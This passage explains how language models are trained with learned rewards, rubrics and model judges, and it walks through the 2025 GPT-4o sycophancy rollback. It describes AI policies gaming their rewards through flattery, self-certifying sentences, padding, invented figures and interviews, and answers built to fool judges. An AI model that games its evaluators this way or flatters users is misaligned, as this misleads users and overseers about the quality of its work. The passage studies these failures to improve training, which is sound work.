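A language model may not be a reliable judge either. In *DeepResearch RewardBench*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) analysed 52 cases in which model judges had misjudged research reports. In 33 of them, the judge had based its decision on qualities other than the ones that mattered for the question. In four, it treated true facts as invented because they were outside its knowledge. In another four, it failed to detect missing or invented sources, often because the report contained precise figures. Used as rewards, these last two kinds of error would train a system to avoid facts the judge may lack, such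 as recent news, and to make up precise figures.

### How the report was made

Some qualities can't be judged from the finished work alone. Christiano's example is an agent that has to draw an original picture and instead copies an existing one with a few changes. The agent needs to look at only one picture to make the copy, but an evaluator would have to consider every existing picture to rule out copying. Even an evaluator who is smarter than the agent may miss the copy, because only the agent has information about where the picture came from.

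The Japan report might quote interviews with twelve shopkeepers. A reward computed only from the finished text gives the same text the same score whether or not the interviews took place. A reward that also uses the log of the system's calls and emails can score the two cases differently.

A log doesn't help if the system reproduces a passage that its network memorized during training. The designer could also reward the system for explaining where its ideas came from in a way that helps the evaluator. But this reward conflicts with the reward for the report, because admitting that a chapter closely follows a rival's study lowers the chapter's score.

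### Learning the reward from comparisons

When nobody can write the reward, researchers usually train a model to learn it from people's judgements. Leike and colleagues set this out as a research programme called *reward modeling*. A reward model learns from users' feedback what they want, and a policy learns by reinforcement learning how to achieve it. The programme built on earlier experiments, including one in 2017 by Christiano and others, in which people gave feedback by comparing trajectories.

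Comparisons are popular because people are bad at giving rewards directly. Leike and colleagues note that when people score an agent's behaviour, their scores often depend on the agent's current policy. The model judges that Liu and colleagues tested also had trouble with scores. They gave most reports 80 or 85 when scoring them one at a time, which produced many ties. Their accuracy rose by an average of 24.8 percentage points when they compared two reports side by side.

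To turn comparisons into a reward, the standard method assumes that each output has a hidden score r and that

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where P(A over B) is the probability that a judge prefers A to B, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the same S-shaped function as in the one-parameter policy. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, after a paper of 1952.

Let A be the report with demand scenarios and B the one with consumer groups. An untrained reward model gives A a score of 0.2 and B a score of 0.5, so it predicts that a reader will prefer A with probability σ(−0.3) = 0.43. The reader prefers A, so training raises A's score by η × (1 − 0.43), where η is the learning rate, and lowers B's score by the same amount. With η = 1, the scores become 0.77 and −0.07, and the predicted probability rises to 0.70.

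In practice, a neural network computes each score from the report's text, so training it on one comparison also changes the scores of similar reports. A limited number of comparisons can therefore supply rewards for any number of new reports.

### What the comparison model assumes

The formula puts all outputs on one scale. If four readers in five prefer A to B, and three in five prefer B to a third report, C, the odds are 4 to 1 and 3 to 2. The formula multiplies these to predict odds of 6 to 1, or an 86% chance, that a reader prefers A to C. But readers might prefer A to B for its evidence, B to C for its insight, and C to A because it is short. If each of these preferences holds two times in three, the best fit gives all three reports the same score and predicts a 50% chance for each pair.

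Wu and colleagues looked for such cycles in a model judge's decisions and found them in only 0.3% of cases. But the judge applied one criterion at a time, which removes the most obvious cause of cycles.

The formula contains only differences between scores, so the scale has no fixed zero. If both reports are useless, the comparison still raises one report's score, and the company can't tell from the scores that neither is worth reading.

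Pooling comparisons from many people also treats them as if they shared the same tastes. If 60% of readers prefer a two-page summary to a full analysis and 40% prefer the reverse, the summary's fitted score is higher by log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. Without a KL penalty or something similar, the policy that maximizes this reward always writes the summary, even though 40% of readers prefer the full analysis. The reward model can avoid this if it has information about who is asking.

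Finally, the method assumes that readers can see what matters, since the data record which report a reader chose, not which was better. If invented interviews make a report livelier, and 70% of readers who can't tell they are invented choose that report, the reward model learns a bonus of log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 for inventing interviews. More comparisons from the same readers would only make the estimate of that bonus more precise. As with other proxies, such errors matter more the harder a designer optimizes the policy against this reward.

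### User approval as a reward

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. Three days later, it began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

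OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this addition and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believes that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

Changing the weight of one signal can change which answer gets the higher reward. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. A frank answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.3 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has half the weight of the main signal, the frank answer wins by 1.15 to 1.05. If the two have equal weight, the flattering answer wins by 1.5 to 1.3, even though the frank answer still scores higher on the main signal.

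OpenAI's pre-release tests didn't prevent the mistake. None of them checked for sycophancy, and the automatic evaluations looked good. A small user trial also went well, but OpenAI judges such trials partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the trial probably shared the faults of the new reward. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

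In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It added that, with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, no single default could suit everyone's preferences.

The case doesn't isolate the effect of user ratings, because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment, and it didn't publish a comparison with the same update trained without the ratings.

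### How well models predict people's judgements

Several studies from 2026 measured how well models predict which of two research reports people will prefer. The largest, *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), collected judgements from 16 experts on 5,651 pairs, with three experts judging each pair. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time. They agreed more on law and science than on the arts and daily life.

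| Study | Judgement to predict | Share predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | The majority view of three experts | GPT-5: 60%; best trained scorer: 66% |
| Hwang and colleagues | Experts' rankings, including ties | Average of four model-scored measures: 52% |
| Wu and colleagues | Human reviewers' preferences, including ties | GPT-5.5: 84%; a more elaborate method: 86% |
| Liu and colleagues | Labels based on detailed criteria, after human checks | Trained reward models: up to 68%; seven large language models: 75% to 92% |

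Most of the spread probably comes from differences between the tests. Lv and colleagues kept only the two best reports on each question, so every choice was close. In Hwang and colleagues' study, two experts agreed on only 55% of pairs, partly because it counted as a disagreement when one expert called a tie and the other had a preference. Wu and colleagues used only 80 pairs, including some with large differences in quality, which are easier to judge. Their more elaborate method missed all seven ties and matched people's judgements of evidence just 59% of the time. Liu and colleagues took their labels from other models, which applied criteria specific to each question, so a high score there is only indirect evidence of agreement with experts.

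The ceiling for a model is higher than the 71.4% agreement between experts, which Lv and colleagues treat as the practical limit. Suppose that in every pair of reports, four in five experts prefer the same one. Two experts then agree 68% of the time, but a model that always picks the more popular report matches the majority of three experts 90% of the time. The best trained scorer therefore has more room to improve than a comparison with 71.4% suggests.

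Hwang and colleagues also compared experts judging questions near their own field with experts judging questions they had written on topics they knew intimately. The model's scores matched 65% of the first group's preferences and 57% of the second's. Hwang and colleagues conclude that model judges resemble people with general knowledge of a field more than they resemble its specialists. The groups had only 60 and 75 pairs, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

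Close comparisons matter most for training, because the reports in a GRPO group all come from the same policy and are often similar in quality. Hwang and colleagues found that agreement falls when the systems being compared are similar. A judge that reliably tells a good research system from a bad one may therefore be much less reliable at ranking eight drafts by the same system.

### Judging and doing

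The main argument for learned rewards is that judging a result is often easier than producing it. The kitchenware company couldn't have written its report, but it can tell a clear answer from a muddled one. Leike and colleagues explicitly base their programme on this assumption. They compare it to looking for a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once. Finding one may take an enormous amount of searching, but checking a proposed trip is quick. They acknowledge exceptions, such as yes-or-no questions, where judging an answer can be as hard as producing it, although asking for an explanation usually makes judging easier.

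Motwani and colleagues tested the idea on short fiction. They define a *generation-verification gap* as

V − G,

where G is the expected quality of a single draft by a model, and V is the expected quality of the draft the model chooses from N of its own. Two small language models compared their drafts in pairs and chose the one that won most often. With GPT-5.2 as the judge of quality, the chosen drafts were better than single drafts even when N was 2. The advantage grew with N and was greater for the larger model.

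A positive gap shows only that the model judges its own work better than chance, which it could do even if judging were as hard for it as writing. If half of a model's drafts are good, worth 1, and half are bad, worth 0, then G = 0.5. If the model picks the good draft 80% of the time when its two drafts differ, V = 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65. Any success rate above 50% would also give a positive gap.

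A judge that does better than chance can be good enough to train a model. Motwani and colleagues had a frozen copy of the smaller model compare story drafts, and rewarded each draft according to how many others it beat. Human judges preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. The method also added new criteria during training, because with a fixed list of criteria and absolute scores, the reward kept rising while the stories stopped improving.

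The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn from a reward that nobody could write as a rule. It is less clear that the same approach would work for the company's report. A judge can assess most of what matters in a story, apart from originality, from the text alone. But the report makes claims about Japan, and a judge without independent information may be no better at assessing them than the system that wrote them.

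For tasks that people can't evaluate alone, Leike and colleagues propose *recursive reward modeling*, which uses the same method to train assistants that help with parts of the evaluation. An assistant might summarize a novel's plot or check that the experiments in a research paper were done correctly. The kitchenware company could use an assistant to open each source and compare it with the report. Leike and colleagues leave open whether the assistants' mistakes would build up from one round to the next.

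Wu and colleagues included a step of this kind, in which a second model checked important claims against their sources. Their method agreed with human reviewers on 69 of 80 pairs, whether or not it used the results of these checks. Checking may still be useful. If the reviewers didn't check the sources themselves, a judge that caught an invented figure would not agree with them more often, and might agree less.

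## Rubrics and model judges as rewards

A reward model trained on comparisons would score the kitchenware company's report without showing why. The company could instead list what it wants, such as a forecast to 2050 and a source for every figure, and have a language model mark each draft against the list. The list is a *rubric*, a term that Chen and colleagues trace to educational assessment, and the language model is a *model judge*. A designer can read and correct a rubric, which is hard to do with a reward model's weights. But the judge still has to tell whether a draft meets each criterion, and somebody has to decide how much each criterion counts.

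### From criteria to an update

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets out the basic pipeline. For each training prompt, a strong language model reads a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria, labelling each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The policy then writes 16 responses, a model judge marks them against the criteria, and a formula turns each response's marks into one number. GRPO uses these numbers as rewards, as it would use the results of a test suite.

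One of the prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidosis too quickly is dangerous. The rubric has seven criteria:

| Criterion | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | Essential | 1.0 |
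| Recommends about 150 over the first four hours | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first dose is only a partial correction | Important | 0.7 |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | Important | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | Important | 0.7 |
| Interprets the blood result behind the formula | Optional | 0.3 |
| Mentions the danger of correcting too fast | Pitfall | 0.9 |

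The simplest formula is a weighted sum,

reward = Σ wⱼ × cⱼ / Σ wⱼ,

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the judge finds that the response meets it and 0 otherwise. A response that meets only the first four criteria gets 3.4/5.3, or 0.64. With a single criterion that a program can check, the formula reduces to an ordinary right-or-wrong reward. In a second version, the judge reads the whole list with its labels and gives the response one mark from 1 to 10, so the designer doesn't have to choose numerical weights.

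Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They tested it on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians. The model did best when the judge used the rubric to give one overall mark. That version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on the same judge's marks without a rubric.

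A smaller experiment helps to separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| What the judge used to mark responses | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Neither a rubric nor a reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
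| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer or a rubric alone adds about 8 points, and the two together add 12. In this table, the weakest rubric method beats marking against a reference answer by 0.3 points, though Gunjal and colleagues write that it does so significantly. Much of a rubric's value may therefore come from the expert knowledge put into it. The criteria also have to fit the prompt, since a fixed list of general ones, such as "the response is concise", did worse.

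### How the combination rule changes the goal

Suppose the rubric for the report on Japan gives 5 points for a correct forecast and 1 point for each of six style criteria, such as clear headings and short paragraphs. A report that meets every style criterion but gets the forecast wrong scores 6/11, or 0.55, while a report with the correct forecast and no style points scores 5/11, or 0.45. If a policy produces both, training favours the report with the wrong forecast, even though each style criterion is worth only a fifth as much as a correct forecast.

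The medical rubric has the same weakness. A response that correctly calculates 780 from the patient's values but then recommends giving all of it earns 1.7 of 5.3 points. One that only recommends the safe dose earns 1.0. A designer could prevent this by making each essential criterion outweigh all the lesser ones combined, but fixed weights can't guarantee that when the number of criteria varies. At these weights, four optional criteria outweigh one essential criterion.

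Gunjal and colleagues found little sign of this problem. Models trained without the labels scored 38.8% on HealthBench, compared with 37.2% for those trained with the full rubric. But HealthBench also adds up points, so a high score can hide a failure to meet an essential criterion.

Another solution is to require a response to meet certain criteria before any others count. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system, RLR3, for tasks that combine images and text. A response gets no reward if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Otherwise it gets the weighted sum.

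A third rule compares two responses on each criterion. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, have a judge give a mark from −2, much worse, to 2, much better, and take the weighted average. The three rules treat the two reports as follows:

| Rule | Polished but wrong | Plain but correct |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Required criterion first, then weighted sum | 0 | 0.45 |
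| Comparison, if the polished report's style is slightly better | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| Comparison, if its style is much better | 0.18 | −0.18 |

Comparing reports can help because the judge can treat the wrong forecast as a large fault and the plain style as a small one. But comparison doesn't solve the problem of weights, because enough large advantages in style can still outweigh the wrong forecast.

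Required criteria have a drawback too, because they can leave a group of responses with no differences in reward to learn from. If a policy meets each of five required criteria half the time, independently, only 3% of its responses meet all five, and every response gets zero reward in 78% of groups of eight.

### Partial success and local blame

An experiment shows this drawback. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, trained the language model Ling-3.0-Flash to write small interactive web applications. Each rubric lists behaviours, such as a panel opening when the user clicks a button.

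Their graded reward gives a response 0 if its format is wrong or its code contains errors, and 0.1 if the code is valid but would fail when run. An application that passes these checks gets between 0.2 and 1, depending on how many criteria it fails and how serious the failures are.

They also used the judge's findings to weight the updates. The judge identifies the code that probably caused each failure. In a response with a negative advantage, the update is three times as strong as usual on that code and one and a half times as strong on related code. In a response with a positive advantage, the update is the usual strength on the faulty code and 20% stronger on the rest. The table gives pass rates on MiniAppBench, a benchmark of such applications.

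| Training | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.85% |
| Reward of 1 for meeting every criterion, otherwise 0 | 27.00% |
| Graded reward | 33.00% |
| Graded reward, with faulty code penalized in every response | 37.00% |
| Graded reward, with blame adjusted to the response's advantage | 41.25% |

The all-or-nothing reward barely helped. The graded reward helped more, but passing on the location of the faults helped most, because a total score gives every line of code the same credit or blame. The pass rate rose for five of the six types of application, but for tools it fell from 31.58% to 24.14%.

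These stages and penalties reflect how serious a failure is, which may be why partial credit helped here but not in Li and colleagues' experiments with test scores.

### Fixed checks where possible

A program can check many rubric criteria without a judge's opinion. In RLR3, Yu and colleagues separate these criteria in each rubric from those that need a judge. If a task asks for the time on a clock in a photograph, a language model extracts the time from the response, and a program compares it with the correct time. A judge scores criteria such as whether the response conveys the same meaning as a reference text, giving each 0, 0.5 or 1. A program could check about 61% of the criteria in their data for training and testing the judge.

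The model that extracts the time isn't given the correct answer, since it might copy that answer instead of using the response. Neither that model nor the judge is given the photograph, because a judge that can read the clock may give credit for a time the response never states. To test these precautions, Yu and colleagues constructed 1,000 faulty responses. The table shows how often the system gave credit it should have withheld.

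| Type of response | RLR3 | Without programmed checks | With the correct answers visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| No final answer | 11.5% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Irrelevant | 1.5% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6% | 7.1% | 7.5% |
| Designed to fool the judge | 18.0% | 21.2% | 22.4% |

On ordinary responses, the three systems were 95.0%, 95.3% and 94.6% accurate, and the one without programmed checks scored highest. This test alone would not have shown most of the difference between them. That difference matters in training because a policy can repeat any response that earns undeserved credit. Even the best of the three credited 18% of the deliberate attacks.

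An image-and-text version of Qwen3 started at an average of 73.5 points on 15 benchmarks. Training with RLR3 rewards raised the average to between 77.7 and 78.2, depending on the training data, while training on final answers alone raised it to between 76.4 and 77.4. The researchers chose the best saved version of each run by its results on the same benchmarks, which probably inflates the scores for both methods.

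In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) trained agents to use tools safely, with reward criteria for the choice of tools, the inputs to those tools, the final response and helpfulness. Fixed programs check everything except whether the agent refused a request, which a model judges. Training reduced Qwen3-8B's average risk score on four safety benchmarks from 52.7% to 15.9%, while its score on ordinary tool use fell from 83.7% to 79.5%. A simpler reward, based on three yes-or-no rules, gave a risk score of 24.2% and a tool-use score of 80.8%.

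A program can run these checks because it can read an agent's tool calls from a log. Fewer of them work for the report on Japan, since deciding whether a source supports the forecast takes judgement.

### Comparing responses under a rubric

For qualities that need judgement, Jia and colleagues have the judge write new criteria for each pair of responses. The judge first lists the differences between the two, then writes weighted criteria about those differences and compares the responses on each criterion. A general set of principles guides the choice of criteria. Programmed checks, for example of a word limit, add to or subtract from the reward.

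On four benchmarks for judges, this method matched the correct labels 89.4% of the time on average. The same judge reached 86.1% when it marked responses one at a time, and the best open reward model trained on comparisons reached 84.3%. Judges often favour a response because it comes first or second, so Jia and colleagues run each comparison in both orders and record a tie if the answers conflict.

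Comparing every pair in a group of eight responses takes 28 judgments, or 56 if each pair is compared in both orders. Jia and colleagues instead pick one response at random and compare the other seven with it. Scoring still took 45% of the time in each training step and used 128 processors.

They then trained the same policy on the same data with three different rewards. It averaged 68.4 on five benchmarks with a reward model, 69.4 with marks for single responses and 71.3 with comparisons. Almost three quarters of the 2.9-point gain over the reward model came from one benchmark, JudgeMark, which rose from 43.8 to 54.4. The score on a test of emotional understanding fell by a point.

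Comparisons seem to matter most when criteria are vague. When Motwani and colleagues trained a model to write short fiction, replacing comparisons with absolute marks reduced its win rate against the original model from 73.9% to 55.7%. When they trained it to answer health questions, the same change reduced its improvement on HealthBench only slightly, from 14.6% to 13.4%. They explain that a judge can mark more consistently whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects than whether a story has a clear plot.

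### Gaming the criteria

A policy learns whatever the judge rewards, including the judge's mistakes. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise.

Noise in a judge's scores averages out over many attempts, but bias does not. Suppose a judge gives an extra 0.05 to any report that ends by stating that it meets all the requirements. A policy that adds this sentence gains 0.05 every time, and more attempts make the gain easier to detect. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* calls this habit self-certification and lists it with length and flattery among the things model judges are biased toward.

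Training can reinforce a trick only if the policy sometimes tries it, so not every bias in the judge leads to gaming. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) therefore measures two quantities before training: how often the judge wrongly accepts each kind of flawed answer, and how often the starting policy writes one. Suppose a judge accepts invented statistics 60% of the time, but the policy writes them only once in 100,000 responses. The judge also accepts "experts agree" as a source 10% of the time, and the policy writes that in one response in 20. In a million responses, the first trick earns undeserved credit 6 times and the second 5,000 times. A designer with limited time should fix the second, even though the judge is much better at catching it.

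In Motwani and colleagues' runs with a fixed rubric and absolute marks, the policy's win rate against the original model levelled off early, at around 55% to 65%, while the reward kept rising. The policy's stories repeated phrases more often, and a few contained stray words in other languages.

One remedy is to add a rule against each trick. Loye and colleagues found that their agents might omit their written reasoning as a shortcut to satisfying the safety criteria, so they subtract 0.6 from the reward when it is missing. Such a rule works only for tricks someone has noticed. A stronger judge is a more general remedy. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that stronger judges greatly reduce undeserved credit but do not eliminate it.

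### Errors in a judge's marks

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, measured several faults in a model judge, Gemini 3 Flash, on 100 invented chatbot conversations. A language model wrote both the conversations and the reference marks, so the errors are relative to those marks and not to marks from a panel of experts. The judge's scores were 0.17 too high on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. It recognized 70% of the responses that were too short, but only 14% of those that were too long. A policy trained with this judge could pad its answers with little risk of losing marks for length.

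The judge also used the ends of its scales too often, and marks that bunch together hide differences between responses. On four graded criteria, including helpfulness, its mark matched the reference exactly only 38% to 58% of the time, though it was within one step 85% to 93% of the time.

Yu and colleagues spread such scores out within each group. If three responses score 0.92, 0.95 and 0.99 on a criterion, and 0.5 is the threshold for a pass, the new scores are 0.5, 0.71 and 1. Scores in a group that passes stay at or above 0.5, so no pass becomes a failure. But the method can conflict with their rule for essential criteria. If a response scores 0.92 on two essential criteria and others in its group reach 0.99, both of its scores can drop to 0.5. Both criteria then count as only partly met, and the response gets no reward.

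The choice of judge made the largest difference. On 80 of the conversations, Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference mark exactly 60.4% of the time, GPT-5.4-nano 51.0% and the much older Llama 3.1 8B 19.4%. Rao and Callison-Burch also tried common remedies, such as shuffling the order of the options, giving the judge examples that were already marked and having several judges vote. Each changed the results by a few points, sometimes for the worse.

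In a separate test, Gemini 3 Flash marked students' answers to university chemistry questions. It agreed with human graders on 78.0% of criteria, and on 80.7% after seeing five marked examples. A small model trained specifically on such answers had reached 86.8%. A general-purpose judge may therefore err on about one criterion in five, even when the subject has definite answers.

### Qualities that no criterion names

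Even a perfect judge can't make up for a rubric that omits something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* separates this failure from errors in judging. It compares a policy before and after training, using a panel of three advanced judges from different model families. The judges preferred the trained policy when they used the rubric, but the original when they judged the responses without it. The trained policy had therefore improved on the listed criteria but become worse overall, and this result held even with strong judges.

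Something similar could happen with the report on Japan. If each criterion is whether the report covers a particular topic, the policy can gain marks by covering every topic briefly. A reader might prefer a report that omits two minor topics but explains how the forecast depends on pensions.

Listing likely mistakes in a rubric has not helped much. Gunjal and colleagues found that their models scored 37.2% on HealthBench whether or not the rubrics included these pitfalls. They suggest it is hard for a model writing a rubric to predict which mistakes a policy will make.

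Writing criteria after seeing the responses works better, at least for judging. On one benchmark, Jia and colleagues' system chose the better response 90.7% of the time when it did this, and 86.2% when it wrote the criteria from the user's request alone. A judge that has seen two reports can detect that one contradicts itself, even if nobody listed consistency as a criterion. But it may also choose criteria that favour the response it already rates higher, a risk Jia and colleagues acknowledge.

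### Rubrics that stop being useful

Even a good rubric becomes less useful as the policy improves. Suppose a rubric has seven criteria and the policy meets each one 99% of the time, independently. All eight responses in a group then get full marks 57% of the time, and when they do, the policy learns nothing from that group. The judge's errors also matter more. If eight responses are equally good and the judge wrongly fails one of them on a single criterion, GRPO's normalization gives that response an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it were the only one that had actually failed.

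Rao and Callison-Burch trained a small Qwen3 model on prompts with detailed instructions, drawn from a set of 402 averaging 7.44 criteria each. The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell in the last two. Criteria about style, phrasing and format improved most, while the policy still failed some criteria about content and facts. The run doesn't show whether the rubric, the small set of prompts or something else caused the decline.

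Motwani and colleagues measured the problem more directly by training models on one criterion at a time, such as character development. Performance on that criterion kept improving for 200 steps, but the overall quality of the stories rose for about 100 steps and then declined.

Their remedy, published in November 2026, is a *rubric curriculum*. Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the earlier ones share the other half equally, so with five criteria, each of the earlier four counts for 12.5%. The policy concentrates on the new criterion before it has had time to exploit the old ones, but still loses reward if it neglects them.

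With this method and comparisons between stories, the model kept improving for more than 1,000 steps. Comparisons alone gave a win rate of 69.6% against the original model, and adding the curriculum raised this to 73.9%. Three other orders of criteria gave between 73.9% and 81.0%, so the benefit did not depend on one carefully chosen order.

The curriculum made a bigger difference on health questions, where the researchers added a criterion every 50 steps. With absolute marks, a fixed rubric improved the HealthBench score by 8.3%, and the curriculum by 13.4%. When training used both the curriculum and comparisons, 13 general criteria slightly outperformed separate rubrics for each question, at 14.6% against 13.5%. This weakens Gunjal and colleagues' conclusion that effective training requires criteria specific to each prompt.

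The method requires many comparisons, 364 per prompt for eight responses and 13 criteria. Somebody also has to supply new criteria, and once these run out, the policy is again trained against a fixed rubric.

### Whether the gains carry over to other judges

A policy trained on one judge's scores may do less well with another judge. Rao and Callison-Burch tested their best checkpoint on 81 held-out prompts. Gemini 3 Flash, the judge that supplied the rewards, scored it 0.039 higher than the original model. With GPT-5.4-mini as the judge and new responses from both models, the difference was 0.023, which could easily be due to chance. The 0.039 figure is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best of ten checkpoints using the same 81 prompts.

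Tests with fixed answers avoid this dependence on a judge. Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics to train a second model on science questions, then tested it on GPQA-Diamond, a difficult multiple-choice test. It scored up to 7% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on the judge's marks without a rubric. This gain is much smaller than the 31% on HealthBench, where GPT-4o-mini supplied both the training rewards and the test scores. The tasks also differ, so the judge may not explain the gap.

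The best evidence of a real improvement is that three professional annotators, who each compared 500 pairs of stories, preferred those from Motwani and colleagues' trained model 70.5% of the time. On a similar writing test, GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's stories 69.3% of the time, DeepSeek V3.2 65.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 59.2%. The annotators, who had no part in the training, thus preferred the trained model's stories at least as often as the model judges did. They compared the trained model only with the original, so their preferences don't show how much the curriculum added to an ordinary rubric.

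Even for stories, the measurements did not all agree. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the trained model higher than the original in direct comparisons, but when it scored stories one at a time from 0 to 100, the trained model averaged 40.0, slightly below the original's 40.8.

The evidence is less direct for work that requires expertise. Physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria, but language models decided whether the answers met them. A higher score is evidence that the answers contain more of what physicians asked for, but a physician who read two complete answers might still prefer the one that didn't come from the trained model, because of something that no criterion mentions.
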